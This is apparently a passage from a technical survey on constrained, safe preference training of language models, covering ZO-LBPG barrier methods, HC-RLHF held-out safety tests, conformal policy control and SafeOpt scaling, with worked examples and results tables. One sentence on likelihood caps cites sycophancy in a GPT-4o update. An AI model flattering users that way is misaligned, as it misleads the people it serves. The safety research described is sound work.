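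A long step could jump over the barrier and violate the constraint, so LB-SGD computes a step short enough that no margin can lose more than half its value. The margins can therefore become small over many steps, but they never reach zero.

Ni and Kamgarpour extended the analysis to sequential decisions and proved that the final policy is nearly optimal under additional assumptions. Their version needs numerical values for the reward and the constraints. Chen and colleagues replaced these values with human judgments in a method called Zeroth-Order Log-Barrier Policy Gradient (ZO-LBPG). "Zeroth-order" means it finds gradients by comparing outcomes at nearby settings, without differentiating a formula.

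### One update of ZO-LBPG

Each update collects fresh judgments, so it is a complete round of preference training on a small scale:

1. The current policy responds to a batch of prompts, and several evaluators judge whether each response meets the constraint. The algorithm converts their answers into an estimated margin and subtracts a confidence width to get a lower bound $\underline\alpha_i$.
2. It nudges the parameters by a small distance $\mu$ in many random directions. Each nudge gives an exploration policy, which answers one of the same prompts.
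3. Evaluators compare each new response with the original one, once for helpfulness and once for each constraint. The algorithm turns these comparisons into gradient estimates.
4. It combines the estimates into the barrier gradient, dividing by $\underline\alpha_i$ instead of the estimated margin. If the estimate is too high, the barrier still pushes back hard enough.
5. It calculates the longest step that it can certify and moves the policy.

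For the gradients in step 3, let $v_n$ be the direction of nudge $n$, a vector of length 1, and let $\Delta_n$ be the difference in helpfulness that the evaluators' choices imply. With $d$ parameters and $N$ pairs, the estimate is

$$\hat h=\frac{d}{\mu}\cdot\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Delta_n v_n$$

Dividing $\Delta_n$ by $\mu$ gives the slope along one direction. The factor $d$ is needed because a random direction captures, on average, only $1/d$ of the gradient's squared length.

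The factor $d/\mu$ also magnifies noise. With eight parameters and $\mu=0.5$, it multiplies every random difference between two responses by 16. To reduce this noise, both policies in a pair use the same random numbers to sample tokens. Their responses are then identical until the policies first choose different tokens, and many pairs of short responses match completely. With separate random numbers, even two copies of the same policy would usually write different responses, and the algorithm would have to average out those differences.

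ZO-LBPG also gives every pair its own direction. One of Liu and colleagues' two methods moves the policy in a single random direction per update. Its gradient estimate is correct on average over many updates but can be far off in any single one. For eight parameters, the typical error would be about 2.6 times the length of the true gradient, even with unlimited feedback, so the estimate can't be used to certify a step.

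To find the longest safe step, the algorithm needs two limits. One is an upper bound $\bar\beta_i$ on how steeply margin $i$ changes along the chosen direction, which it gets from the gradient estimate plus a confidence width. The other is a smoothness constant $M_V$, which limits how fast the slope itself can change. Over a distance $u$, the margin can then fall by at most $u\bar\beta_i+\tfrac12M_Vu^2$. This is no more than half of $\underline\alpha_i$ as long as

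$$u\;\le\;\frac{\underline\alpha_i}{\sqrt{M_V\,\underline\alpha_i}+2\bar\beta_i}$$

Suppose $M_V=1$ and $\bar\beta_i=0.3$. With a lower bound of 0.20, the policy may move 0.19, which can reduce the margin by at most 0.08. With a lower bound of 0.05, it may move only 0.06. A second limit on the step ensures that the barrier objective increases.

### The safety theorem

Chen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-T\delta$ over $T$ updates, every training policy has constraint margins of at least $c\eta$ and every exploration policy has margins of at least $c\eta/2$. The constant is

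$$c=\frac32\left(\frac{\ell}{18\,m\,L_V}\right)^{m}$$

where $L_V$ is the Lipschitz constant of the constraint values and $\ell$ comes from the fourth of these assumptions:

- The developer knows a starting policy that satisfies every constraint with room to spare.
- The probability of each judgment is a known increasing function of utility, such as the logistic function.
- The log-probabilities of the policy's actions have bounded first and second derivatives, which supply $L_V$ and $M_V$.
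- Near the boundary, some direction improves all the nearly violated constraints at once, at a rate of at least $\ell$.
- The nudges are small enough, and the estimates accurate enough, for the chosen $\eta$.

The fourth assumption can fail when constraints conflict. If one limits harmful answers and another limits needless refusals, some policies close to both limits may be unable to improve on one without getting worse on the other. The barrier would then have no direction in which to push the policy away from both limits.

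With a single constraint, once the margin falls below $\eta\ell/(6L_V)$, the barrier outweighs the helpfulness objective and the next update can't lower the margin. The update that takes it below this threshold can at most halve it, so the margin never falls below $\eta\ell/(12L_V)$, which equals $c\eta$. With several constraints, the proof shows only that the product of the small margins stops falling, so one margin can still shrink while another grows. Since $\ell$ can't exceed $L_V$, the guaranteed margin for $\eta=0.05$ is at most about 0.004 with one constraint and less than one millionth with three.

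In SafeOpt, $\delta$ is the failure probability for the whole search, but here it applies to a single update, so the risk adds up over training. For 95% confidence that 300 updates all stay inside the constraint, $\delta$ would have to be about 0.00017.

### What it shares with SafeOpt

Both methods start from a policy or setting that satisfies the constraint with some margin, and both assume a limit on how abruptly the constraint's value can change. They take a step only if a pessimistic estimate shows that it will still satisfy the constraint.

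ZO-LBPG has no Gaussian process and no map of the safe set. It uses its judgments for one update and then collects new ones, so it needs many more labels than SafeOpt, where each measurement also provides information about neighboring settings and remains useful for the rest of the search. The advantage is that ZO-LBPG needs no kernel. Usmanova and colleagues point out that their barrier method, unlike Gaussian-process methods, doesn't depend on a suitable prior. It does need smoothness constants, which can be just as hard to verify. Collecting new judgments for each update may also help when users' prompts shift slowly during training, although the theorem assumes that they don't.

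ZO-LBPG doesn't build a map of which policies are safe, so it never tests a policy just to find out whether more of the space is safe. It follows a single path of policies that improve the objective, and its safety guarantee covers only policies on or near that path. SafeOpt can give the developer a set of certified settings to choose from.

The two theorems also compare the result with different optima. SafeOpt comes close to the best setting in its safely reachable set, whereas ZO-LBPG comes close to the best of all policies that satisfy the constraints. ZO-LBPG's result depends on assumptions which imply that any safe policy where the barrier gradient is almost zero is already nearly optimal, so no unsafe gap can separate the search from a much better region. This is plausible if the parameters can set the probability of every action separately. For a small adapter, the theorem adds an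 error term for what the adapter can't express, multiplied by at least 13 even with a single constraint.

### A simulated problem with a known optimum

Chen and colleagues first tested the method on an artificial problem with six states, three actions in each, and a policy with 18 parameters. They designed the problem so that actions with higher rewards tended to score lower on safety, and the best unconstrained policy violated all three constraints. Because they had defined the problem, they could calculate the best possible reward within the constraints, which was 5.31. The starting policy earned 3.87.

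The experiments compared ZO-LBPG with an adapted version of one of Liu and colleagues' primal-dual methods over 2,000 updates and ten random seeds. The low-noise runs used 64 simulated evaluators per question. The high-noise runs used 8 evaluators per question and a quarter as many responses as the low-noise runs.

| | Training policies that violated a constraint | Lowest margin, training policies | Lowest margin, exploration policies | Final shortfall in reward |
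|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-LBPG, low noise | 0% | +0.081 | +0.052 | 0.58 |
| ZO-LBPG, high noise | 0% | +0.127 | +0.048 | 0.93 |
| Primal-dual, low noise | 66.6% | −0.118 | −0.192 | 0.08 |
| Primal-dual, high noise | 68.9% | −0.179 | −0.242 | 0.18 |

ZO-LBPG closed about 60% of the initial gap to the best reward in the low-noise runs and 35% in the high-noise runs, while the primal-dual method closed 94% and 87%. More noise slowed ZO-LBPG but didn't make it unsafe, because wider confidence intervals lead to shorter steps.

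The other runs help explain the difference. Sharing random numbers in the primal-dual method lowered its violation rate only from 66.6% to 64.1%, so noisy gradients weren't the main problem. The constraint's multiplier kept swinging too far in both directions. For ZO-LBPG, using separate random numbers increased the shortfall from 0.58 to 0.65, and doubling the number of comparison pairs reduced it to 0.48. No policy in either variant violated a constraint.

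The comparison is somewhat unfavorable to the primal-dual method. Chen and colleagues chose its step sizes to bring the average margin in the second half of training as close to zero as possible, which puts the policy right at the boundary. With other step sizes, 33% to 83% of the training policies still violated the constraint, but none of the runs used a stricter limit as a buffer. The worst margin was −0.118, so a modest buffer might have removed most violations and kept much of the advantage in reward, though without any guarantee.

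### Eight parameters of a language model

Chen and colleagues' second experiment used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model whose weights were frozen. The eight-parameter adapter acted on two of the model's 36 layers. The policy answered prompts from a public safety dataset in at most 128 tokens. Reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project scored every answer on scales from 0 to 5, and the researchers used these scores to simulate 256 evaluators per question.

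| | Training policies with a negative estimated margin | Lowest estimated margin | Helpfulness, last 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-LBPG | 0% | +0.025 | 2.74 |
| Primal-dual | 43.5% | −0.51 | 2.94 |
| No constraint | 91.7% | −1.03 | 3.52 |

All runs started at a helpfulness of 2.39, so ZO-LBPG achieved about 64% of the primal-dual method's gain. Constraint violations explain part of the difference, because the primal-dual method averaged 2.86 when its policy was within the constraint. The remaining difference of 0.12 is due to ZO-LBPG being more conservative.

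The lowest estimated margin was +0.025, with a standard error of about 0.05, so that estimate alone can't rule out a violation. But the margin fell from 0.89 at the start and then stayed near 0.17. Among several hundred estimates this noisy, the lowest would be about 0.15 below the true value by chance, so we would expect this result if no policy had a true margin far below 0.17.

Most of the remaining margin comes from uncertainty, and only a small part comes from the barrier. If a small move gains as much helpfulness as it loses in harmlessness, the gain and the barrier's penalty balance when the lower bound equals $\eta$, which was 0.05. The confidence width was 2.86 standard errors, or about 0.14, so the margin should settle near 0.19. More judgments would narrow the confidence width and let the policy move closer to the boundary.

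The evidence for the exploration policies is weaker than for the training policies. Each exploration policy answered only one prompt, far too few to estimate its margin, so Chen and colleagues could only check the average margin over the 512 policies in each update. For ZO-LBPG, that average was never significantly negative, but a few unsafe policies would not have shown up in it. In the artificial problem, by contrast, any policy's margin can be calculated from the known rewards and transitions.

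The same cost model also simulated the evaluators and measured the result, so the experiment can't reveal harm that this model overlooks.

### Constants measured from the runs

Neither experiment met the conditions of the theorem. Chen and colleagues used $\delta=0.05$ with 2,000 updates and $\delta=0.1$ with 300, so the probability bound $1-T\delta$ is −99 and −29, and a negative bound guarantees nothing. This is the easiest problem to fix. For 95% confidence over the 300 updates, the confidence width would have to grow from 2.86 to about 4.6 standard errors, or from 0.14 to 0.23, and the policy would stop somewhat farther from the boundary.

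The researchers set the smoothness constants from measurements instead of proofs. In the artificial problem, the theoretical formula puts $M_V$ at 89 or more, but they used 0.5, five times the largest curvature measured along the runs. For the language model they used 1, again five times the largest measured value. They also used the gradient limit of 0.5 to decide how far the exploration policies could move. These are reasonable engineering choices, but they give up the guarantee.

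The theorem's accuracy requirement is much further from being met. With one constraint, $\eta=0.05$ and gradients no longer than 0.5, the confidence width on the margin must be below two millionths. The actual width was 0.14, more than 80,000 times as large. Because the width shrinks with the square root of the number of responses, meeting the requirement would take billions of times as many responses. The experiments are therefore evidence that the barrier and the step rule work well with plausible constants. The theorem explains why they might, but it didn't certify any of the policies.

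### The number of judgments

With $m$ constraints, each update needs

$$m\,N_cM_c+(1+m)\,N\,M$$

judgments, where $N_c$ is the number of responses that evaluators judge one at a time, $N$ is the number of pairs, and $M_c$ and $M$ are the numbers of evaluators. The language-model run had one constraint, 1,024 single responses, 512 pairs and 256 evaluators for each question. This comes to $262{,}144+262{,}144=524{,}288$ judgments per update, and about 157 million if all 300 updates ran.

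At ten seconds each, the judgments would take roughly 437,000 hours. Dai and colleagues employed 70 annotators, who would need about three years of full-time work to provide enough judgments to train these eight parameters once. The computation takes only around ten hours on a single H100 processor.

Each question needs many evaluators because converting a share of votes into a utility introduces a bias that shrinks only as the number of votes grows. Constraining the failure rate instead would avoid this conversion, though the theorem would need adapting to this kind of constraint. The first half of the count would then need only one yes-or-no judgment per response, which would reduce it from 262,144 to 1,024. The comparisons for the gradients would still be needed.

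Training can use fewer judgments if slower progress is acceptable. The high-noise runs on the artificial problem used 41 million judgments each, compared with 1.3 billion in the low-noise runs, and still had no violations. However, in Chen and colleagues' analysis, the number of judgments needed for a final policy within about $\varepsilon$ of the best grows as $1/\varepsilon^8$, so halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies it by 256. The number of judgments also rises steeply with the number of parameters.

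At this scale, AI models would have to do nearly all the judging. People would no longer read responses from every intermediate policy, which would remove one of the main reasons for keeping all of those policies safe. The guarantee would still matter wherever the policies talk to users or act on real systems during training.

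## Testing or limiting a trained candidate before it is used

If nobody reads or relies on the outputs of intermediate policies, a developer can let those policies violate the constraint and check only the final candidate. This takes far fewer judgments than certifying every update, and it works for models of any size. HC-RLHF runs a statistical test on the final candidate and discards the candidate if it fails. Conformal policy control keeps the candidate but limits how much more likely any response can be than it would be under a policy already known to be safe.

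### A safety test on held-out prompts

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a final test to Safe RLHF. Its method, HC-RLHF, follows the Seldonian framework, in which an algorithm returns either a solution or nothing, and the probability that it returns an unsafe solution is at most a chosen $\delta$. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) links this framework to safe Bayesian optimization by classing a Gaussian-process method for tuning controllers as "quasi-Seldonian".

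HC-RLHF has four steps:

1. Developers split the prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. They train a candidate on the first set, maximizing reward under a cost limit that is deliberately too strict.
3. The candidate answers every test prompt once, and the cost model scores the answers.
4. The developers compute an upper confidence bound on the mean cost. If it is at most zero they accept the candidate, and otherwise the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

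With $m$ test answers, mean cost $\bar c$ and standard deviation $s$, the bound comes from Student's t-test:

$$U=\bar c+\frac{s}{\sqrt m}\,t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$$

Suppose $\delta=0.1$, the mean cost is −0.1 and the standard deviation is 1.5. With 1,000 answers, the bound is about −0.04, so the candidate passes. With only 200 answers, the bound rises to about +0.04 and the candidate fails. It needs about 370 answers to pass at this mean and standard deviation.

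Testing more answers mainly helps good candidates pass. A candidate with a true mean cost of −0.1 passes about 37% of the time with 200 answers, 80% with 1,000 and over 99% with 4,000. A candidate with a true mean cost of exactly zero passes 10% of the time, whatever the sample size. One with a true mean cost of +0.05 passes about 1% of the time with 1,000 answers.

The stricter limit in step 2 makes a failed test less likely. Training tries out many policies on the same prompts, and some will look safer there than they are. The limit is therefore

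$$\bar c+K s\le\tau,\qquad K=4\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,b-1}}{\sqrt b}+2\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}}{\sqrt m}$$

where $b$ is the number of answers in a training batch and $\tau$ is the cost limit, normally zero. With 128 answers per batch, 4,000 test answers and the same standard deviation as before, training aims for a mean cost of −0.74 or less, although a mean of −0.03 would be enough to pass. This formula supplies the rule that Safe RLHF lacks for the size of its safety buffer, though Chittepu and colleagues chose the factors 4 and 2 by experiment.

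### What passing the test means

By the theorem, HC-RLHF returns an unsafe policy with probability at most $\delta$. The guarantee needs no kernel, no Lipschitz constant and no limit on how far the candidate has moved, because the developer measures the candidate itself instead of inferring its safety from nearby candidates. It assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed and that users' prompts resemble the test prompts.

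The first assumption is reasonable for thousands of moderately varied costs but poor for rare failures. Suppose a candidate may fail at most 2% of the time and is tested on only 50 answers. If none fails, the standard deviation is zero and the candidate passes. A policy that fails 2.5% of the time would produce 50 clean answers in 28% of tests, so the real risk of accepting it is nearly three times the stated 10%. Hoeffding's inequality, which the paper offers as an alternative, needs only a known range for the costs. But if costs can range from −10 to 10, certifying the candidate with a mean of −0.1 takes about 46,000 answers.

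Although a policy just over the limit has only about a 10% chance of passing the test, unsafe policies can make up a much larger share of those accepted. If training produced 90 candidates just over the limit and 10 well below it, about 9 of the first group and all 10 of the second would pass, so nearly half of the accepted policies would be unsafe. When training is repeated, each further test adds another chance of accepting an unsafe policy.

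A more basic difficulty is that nothing fixes what a cost of zero means. Safe RLHF uses harm labels to set the zero of its cost scale, but Chittepu and colleagues left those labels out and trained their cost model on comparisons alone. A model that raised every cost by 5 would fit those comparisons equally well, yet almost every candidate would then fail the test. Passing therefore doesn't establish that a candidate's answers are harmless.

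Even with safety labels, a cost model's zero point may be off. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, note that $k$ responses to a prompt supply $k$ labels but $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. They construct a case with five responses in which one labeled safe gets an unsafe score because it is slightly worse than other safe ones. In one of their real examples, the Safe RLHF cost model rated a refusal unsafe even though the refusal warned that social engineering is dangerous and unethical. They instead train a classifier on yes-or-no labels, which gives the score an absolute meaning. But their guarantee concerns the exact solution of a training problem, so a policy trained this way would still need a held-out test.

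Testing on held-out prompts doesn't correct errors in the cost model. Training pushes the policy toward answers to which this model gives low cost scores, including harmful answers whose harm it underestimates. The same model then scores the test answers. Having people label those answers instead would remove this weakness. At ten seconds each, 4,000 labels would take about 11 hours, but the annotators would be reading answers from a policy that nobody has certified.

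The test checks the mean, so Entesari and Fazlyab's objection to average constraints applies to both the test and conformal policy control.

### Results for HC-RLHF

Chittepu and colleagues trained three models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B, on four A100 processors. They compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, using the same reward and cost models for both, and had GPT-4o mini judge pairs of answers:

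| Judged on | Model | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, 83 prompts | Llama 3.2 3B | 28% | 55% | 17% |
| | Qwen2.5-3B | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Helpfulness, 100 prompts | Llama 3.2 3B | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| | Qwen2.5-3B | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Harmlessness, 100 prompts | Llama 3.2 3B | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| | Qwen2.5-3B | 49% | 18% | 33% |

The advantage in helpfulness is too large to be due to chance. The method is meant to improve harmlessness, but its advantage there could be due to chance for either model taken alone. It also isn't clear why a stricter cost limit would make answers more helpful.

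A second comparison used progressively tighter cost limits on Llama 3.2 3B, with 72,000 prompts for training and 4,000 for the test. Both methods produced a safe model at limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF did at −9 and −12. This suggests that the stricter training limit works, but each result is from a single run. When the limit isn't zero, the test has to subtract it from every cost, but the printed algorithm omits this step.

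To check the theorem, they ran HC-RLHF 30 times on the smallest model with resampled sets of 1,000 training prompts, a limit of zero and a permitted failure rate of 10% ($\delta=0.1$). No run returned an unsafe model. However, a method with a true failure rate of 9.5% would still have no failures in 30 runs 5% of the time, so the true rate could be close to the permitted one. Every candidate also passed the test, so the experiment doesn't show the test stopping an unsafe one.

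### Capping the likelihood ratio

A failed test leaves the developer with nothing to show for the training. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, instead mix the candidate with a safe policy as far as necessary. Conformal methods use examples with known outcomes to choose a setting so that a guarantee holds on average for the next example, without a model of how the data arise. Here the setting is a cap $\beta$ on the likelihood ratio between the candidate $\pi_t$ and the safe policy $\pi_0$:

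$$\pi^{(\beta)}(y\mid x)=\frac{\min\big(\pi_t(y\mid x),\;\beta\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\big)}{\psi},\qquad \psi=\sum_y\min\big(\pi_t(y\mid x),\;\beta\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\big)$$

The numerator lowers the probability of every response that has become more than $\beta$ times as likely. Dividing by $\psi$, the total probability that remains, makes the probabilities sum to one again.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. Training has made a good one about twice as likely and a dangerous one twenty times as likely:

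| | Safe policy | Candidate | $\beta=2$ | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old answer | 70% | 38% | 38.8% | 55.9% | 70% |
| Better answer | 29.9% | 60% | 61.0% | 44.0% | 29.9% |
| Dangerous answer | 0.1% | 2% | 0.20% | 0.15% | 0.1% |
| $\psi$ | | | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

A cap of 2 removes 90% of the dangerous answers and keeps the whole improvement. A cap of 0.5 is below every likelihood ratio in the table, so the capped policy is exactly the safe policy.

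The cap also limits the KL divergence. For any response,

$$\frac{\pi^{(\beta)}(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}=\frac{\min\big(\pi_t(y\mid x)/\pi_0(y\mid x),\;\beta\big)}{\psi}\le\frac{\beta}{\psi}$$

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over responses from the capped policy, and an average can't exceed the largest possible value, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^{(\beta)}\,\|\,\pi_0\big)\le\log\frac{\beta}{\psi}$$

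With $\beta=2$ the limit is 0.71 nats, and the actual divergence in the example is 0.21.

The bound on the ratio is more useful than the bound on its average. Summing it over any set of responses shows that the capped policy produces responses from that set at most $\beta/\psi$ times as often as the safe policy does. This holds even for behavior that nobody measures, such as the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update. A cap relative to the previous version would have limited how many times more often flattering answers could appear, but this would have helped only if the previous version rarely flattered users. As with a relative threshold, the reference has to stay fixed, because an increase of 1.5 times in each of ten rounds compounds to a factor of about 58.

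### Choosing the cap from old data

A bound of $\beta/\psi$ times the old failure rate is often higher than necessary, since the answers that became more likely may be harmless. Prinster and colleagues therefore estimate the failure rate of each capped policy from answers the safe policy has already given. If the capped policy is three times as likely as the safe one to give some answer, that answer counts three times. On average, this reweighting gives the capped policy's failure rate without running that policy.

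Choosing the loosest cap whose estimate stays within the tolerance $\alpha$ favors caps whose estimates are too low by chance. The method reduces this bias in two ways. It adds one imaginary answer with the worst possible loss and the largest weight any answer could have. It also searches from the tightest cap toward looser ones and stops as soon as an estimate exceeds the tolerance, even if a looser cap would pass.

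Suppose 20 of 2,000 answers from the safe policy failed, the tolerance is 3%, and the weights of the 2,000 answers add up to 2,000 at every cap:

| Cap $\beta$ | $\psi$ | Combined weight of the 20 failures | Weight of the imaginary failure | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 30 | 2.5 | 1.6% |
| 4 | 0.92 | 45 | 4.3 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.97 | 75 | 8.2 | 4.1% |

The search accepts a cap of 4 and stops at 8. Like SafeOpt, it starts from a policy known to be safe, moves outward and never jumps across a gap. The developer knows exactly how each cap changes the probabilities, so the search doesn't need to assume how fast the failure rate changes.

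Reweighted data hold less information than fresh data. If a tenth of the 2,000 answers have a weight of 5 and the rest share the remaining weight equally, the estimate is about as precise as one from 720 fresh answers. The farther the capped policy moves, the more the estimate depends on a few heavily weighted answers.

### The guarantee and its stability term

The theorem bounds the expected loss of the next answer:

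$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}]\le\alpha+\max(\alpha,\,B-\alpha)\,\varepsilon$$

Losses lie between 0 and $B$. The stability term $\varepsilon$ is the average relative change in the chosen cap when one calibration example replaces another. With $\alpha=3\%$ and $B=1$, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 permits a failure rate of 4%, while an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 permits 12.7%. Each cap in the table above is double the one before, so swapping an example either leaves the chosen cap unchanged or changes it by a factor of two, and $\varepsilon$ is roughly the chance that a single swap changes the cap. Small tolerances require a very stable selection, which takes a lot of calibration data.

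Older conformal methods avoided the extra term by requiring that a more cautious setting never increase the loss. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) separates their proof into two steps, in which this condition makes the selection stable and stability then controls the risk. Capping a policy doesn't satisfy the condition, so stability must be assumed separately and the extra term remains. For a closely related procedure, Prinster and colleagues construct an example with three loss functions where the search follows every rule but the average loss is still 1.5 times the tolerance. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) also bounds the excess above the target but doesn't remove it. A developer can allow for the excess by recomputing the selection with altered examples to estimate how much it changes, then aiming for a lower tolerance.

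The theorem also requires a safe policy whose expected loss is at most $\alpha$, a stable mix of prompts, and exact weights. After several rounds, the calibration data come from several policies, and computing the exact weights would require summing over every possible order of the data. The practical algorithm instead treats the old data as draws from one mixture of the past policies and assumes that the largest weight in a sample is the largest possible. Both shortcuts are sensible, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

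### Drawing answers from the capped policy

Computing $\psi$ exactly would mean summing over every possible response, but rejection sampling avoids this. The candidate drafts a complete answer, and the system accepts it with probability

$$\min\Big(1,\;\frac{\beta\,\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\Big)$$

or asks for another draft. In the three-answer example with $\beta=2$, it always accepts the old answer, almost always the better one, and the dangerous one 10% of the time. The overall acceptance rate is $\psi$, so a cap of 4 with $\psi=0.92$ requires 1.09 drafts per answer on average. The safe policy can write the drafts instead, with an acceptance rate of $\psi/\beta$. That takes 4.3 drafts in the same case, but works better when the cap is very tight.

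The system needs more resources than these figures suggest, because it has to keep both models in memory and compute the probability of each draft under both. It also can't show the user any words until it has accepted the whole answer. Small changes in token probability multiply over a long answer. If each of 300 tokens becomes 5% more likely, the whole answer becomes about two million times as likely, and a cap of 4 would reject nearly every such draft.

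### Twenty rounds of DPO on a small sequence model

In the experiment closest to repeated preference training, Prinster and colleagues designed artificial sequences of 32 symbols, a task that imitates the search for better proteins. A sequence scores higher the more of four hidden patterns it contains, and it is infeasible if it contains a forbidden pair of neighboring symbols. They first used a genetic algorithm to produce about 100,000 scored sequences. On these they trained Pythia, a transformer with 14 million parameters, to turn a sequence into a better one, and used it as the safe policy. They then ran 20 rounds of sampling, scoring and DPO, and capped each new policy before it generated anything.

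The share of infeasible samples quickly rose above 80% without the cap. The cap let the developers set that share through $\alpha$ while the scores continued to improve. Moderate control gave slightly better final results than no control, probably because fewer samples were wasted.

"Moderate" here means a tolerance above 0.6, so more than half of the samples could be infeasible. That rate is useful in a search for molecules but far too high for dangerous answers. The researchers chose DPO because earlier work had found it prone to infeasible samples, which makes the uncontrolled case look especially bad. The model is about 200 times smaller than the 3-billion-parameter models in the HC-RLHF tests, its answers are short, and their feasibility can be checked without error using a fixed rule. The experiment shows that a cap can hold down a failure rate through repeated DPO, but it does not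 show that this works for conversation.

The paper's other experiments are further from preference training. One used a Gaussian process to choose which records to learn from next in three datasets, on robot arms, aircraft wing noise and medical spending. The method favored records with uncertain predictions, which an artificial constraint often marked as infeasible. The cap kept violations at the 20% target over ten selections, and in some cases the final predictions were more accurate than without it. The experiment gave infeasible records noisier labels, so avoiding them was likely to help.

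The medical question-answering experiment filtered answers that GPT-3.5 Turbo had already written to nearly 4,900 questions. It split the answers into separate claims and removed those below a confidence threshold, to limit the share of false claims among those left. A stricter threshold can increase that share, for example when the claim with the highest confidence is false, so older conformal methods don't apply directly. The new procedure met its targets, from 0.5% to 10%, and kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives, often many more. This supports the statistical method behind the cap, but the experiment didn't test limiting a policy update, because the underlying model never changed.

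### Accepting a policy or regulating it

HC-RLHF's guarantee applies to one particular policy. If that policy was unsafe, the method had at most a 10% chance of letting it through. Conformal policy control's guarantee applies to an average over prompts and possible sets of calibration data. A 3% tolerance would allow a failure rate of 1% for half of all calibration sets and 5% for the other half, and the developer wouldn't know which kind they had. The first guarantee is more useful to a company about to release one model to millions of people. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that neither guarantee is stronger in every respect, and stress that a Seldonian test can certify a policy but can't make an unsafe one usable.

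After a failed test, the developer has to keep the old model or train again, and the old model is a good fallback only if it is safe. Under conformal control, a poor candidate leads to a tighter cap and a smaller improvement, and in the worst case the developer is left with the safe policy. This would waste less of the preference training, because even a flawed round usually contains some improvement worth keeping.

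The two methods also need different data. HC-RLHF needs fresh answers from every new candidate, so someone or something has to evaluate an uncertified policy. Conformal control needs judgments only on answers from policies already in use, which suits a constraint that also protects annotators. However, it adds computation to every answer for as long as the policy is in service, whereas an accepted HC-RLHF candidate runs without extra computation.

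A developer could do both by capping the candidate first and then testing fresh answers from the capped policy. Capping first would limit what the people labeling those answers might see. The test would then provide evidence about the policy that users will get, instead of an average over calibration sets.

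## Scaling from a few parameters to a language model

A held-out safety test needs about as many labels for a large model as for a small one. SafeOpt scales far worse because it has to explore the space of settings, which grows exponentially with the number of parameters. After their drone flights with two parameters, Berkenkamp and colleagues described the algorithm as mostly applicable to low-dimensional problems. With many parameters, choosing the next trial takes too much computation, and a suitable Gaussian process is hard to specify.

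### Grids and information gain

SafeOpt needs a finite list of settings, because it finds expanders by checking which uncertified settings a safe one could add. The usual list is a grid. The table shows how the grid grows if each of $d$ parameters can take 10 values. The last column gives the standard bound on the information gain for the squared-exponential kernel, $(\log T)^{d+1}$, after $T=1{,}000$ trials and without constants:

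| Parameters | Grid points | Bound on information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 48 |
| 2 | 100 | 330 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 2,300 |
| 8 | 100 million | 36 million |

If half of the 100 million points are safe, SafeOpt may have to check up to $2.5\times10^{15}$ pairs of safe and uncertified points after every trial. The grid is still coarse, because ten values between 0 and 1 put neighbors 0.11 apart. With $L=1.5$, a setting therefore needs a certified margin of 0.17 to add its nearest neighbor to the safe set. Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces*, consider SafeOpt difficult to apply to more than three parameters for this reason.

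A random list of settings is shorter but doesn't solve the problem. Two random points in a unit cube with 1,000 dimensions are about 13 apart. Among 10,000 such points, the nearest neighbor of any one is still about 12 away, which is farther than any realistic margin reaches.

The information gain determines the width of the confidence intervals. Each noisy measurement provides a limited amount of information, so with noise of 0.1 and a prior variance of 1, the gain from 1,000 trials can't exceed about 2,300, however many parameters there are. The bound in the table reaches this level at three parameters. At eight, it is looser than the noise-based limit until the search has made trillions of trials.

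If the information gain is 2,300 instead of 5, StageOpt's interval widens from 1.4 to 7.8 standard deviations on either side. SafeOpt's theorem also stops being useful if $\gamma_t$ grows in proportion to $t$. It guarantees a near-optimal setting once $t/(\beta_t\gamma_t)$ passes a fixed value, but this ratio would then fall with every trial.

Wide intervals make the search stop early, possibly at the seed, but they don't make it unsafe. Developers can narrow the intervals somewhat by computing their width from the information the trials have actually provided, which is usually less than the theoretical maximum. According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, such intervals are often not much wider than those set by the usual rules of thumb. But they still don't show what lies in the parts of a large space that the search has never visited.

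### Searching without a grid

Kirschner and colleagues' LineBO method searches one line at a time. It draws a line through the best setting found so far, runs Bayesian optimization along that line, then repeats from the new best setting. All lines share one Gaussian process. The safe version, SafeLineBO, runs SafeOpt on each line. This is easy because the safe set on a line is an interval, and only its two ends can be expanders.

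Every SafeLineBO trial is safe under the same assumptions as in SafeOpt, but the method may not reach the best setting that SafeOpt could reach. If the safe set is shaped like a U, with the starting point at the top of one arm and the best setting at the top of the other, SafeOpt can work its way around the bend. SafeLineBO can't cross the gap in a straight line, and it won't go around if the settings at the bottom are worse than its starting point. If the safe set is convex, a straight safe line to the optimum always exists.

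The search also slows as the number of relevant directions grows. Without safety constraints, the error after $K$ random lines shrinks at least as fast as $K^{-2/(d_e-1)}$, apart from the error in searching each line. Here $d_e$ is the effective dimension, the number of independent directions in which the function changes. Reducing that bound tenfold takes 10 times as many lines if $d_e=3$ and about 3,200 times as many if $d_e=8$. Progress is much faster close to an optimum where the function is strongly convex, and the number of lines needed there grows only in proportion to the number of parameters.

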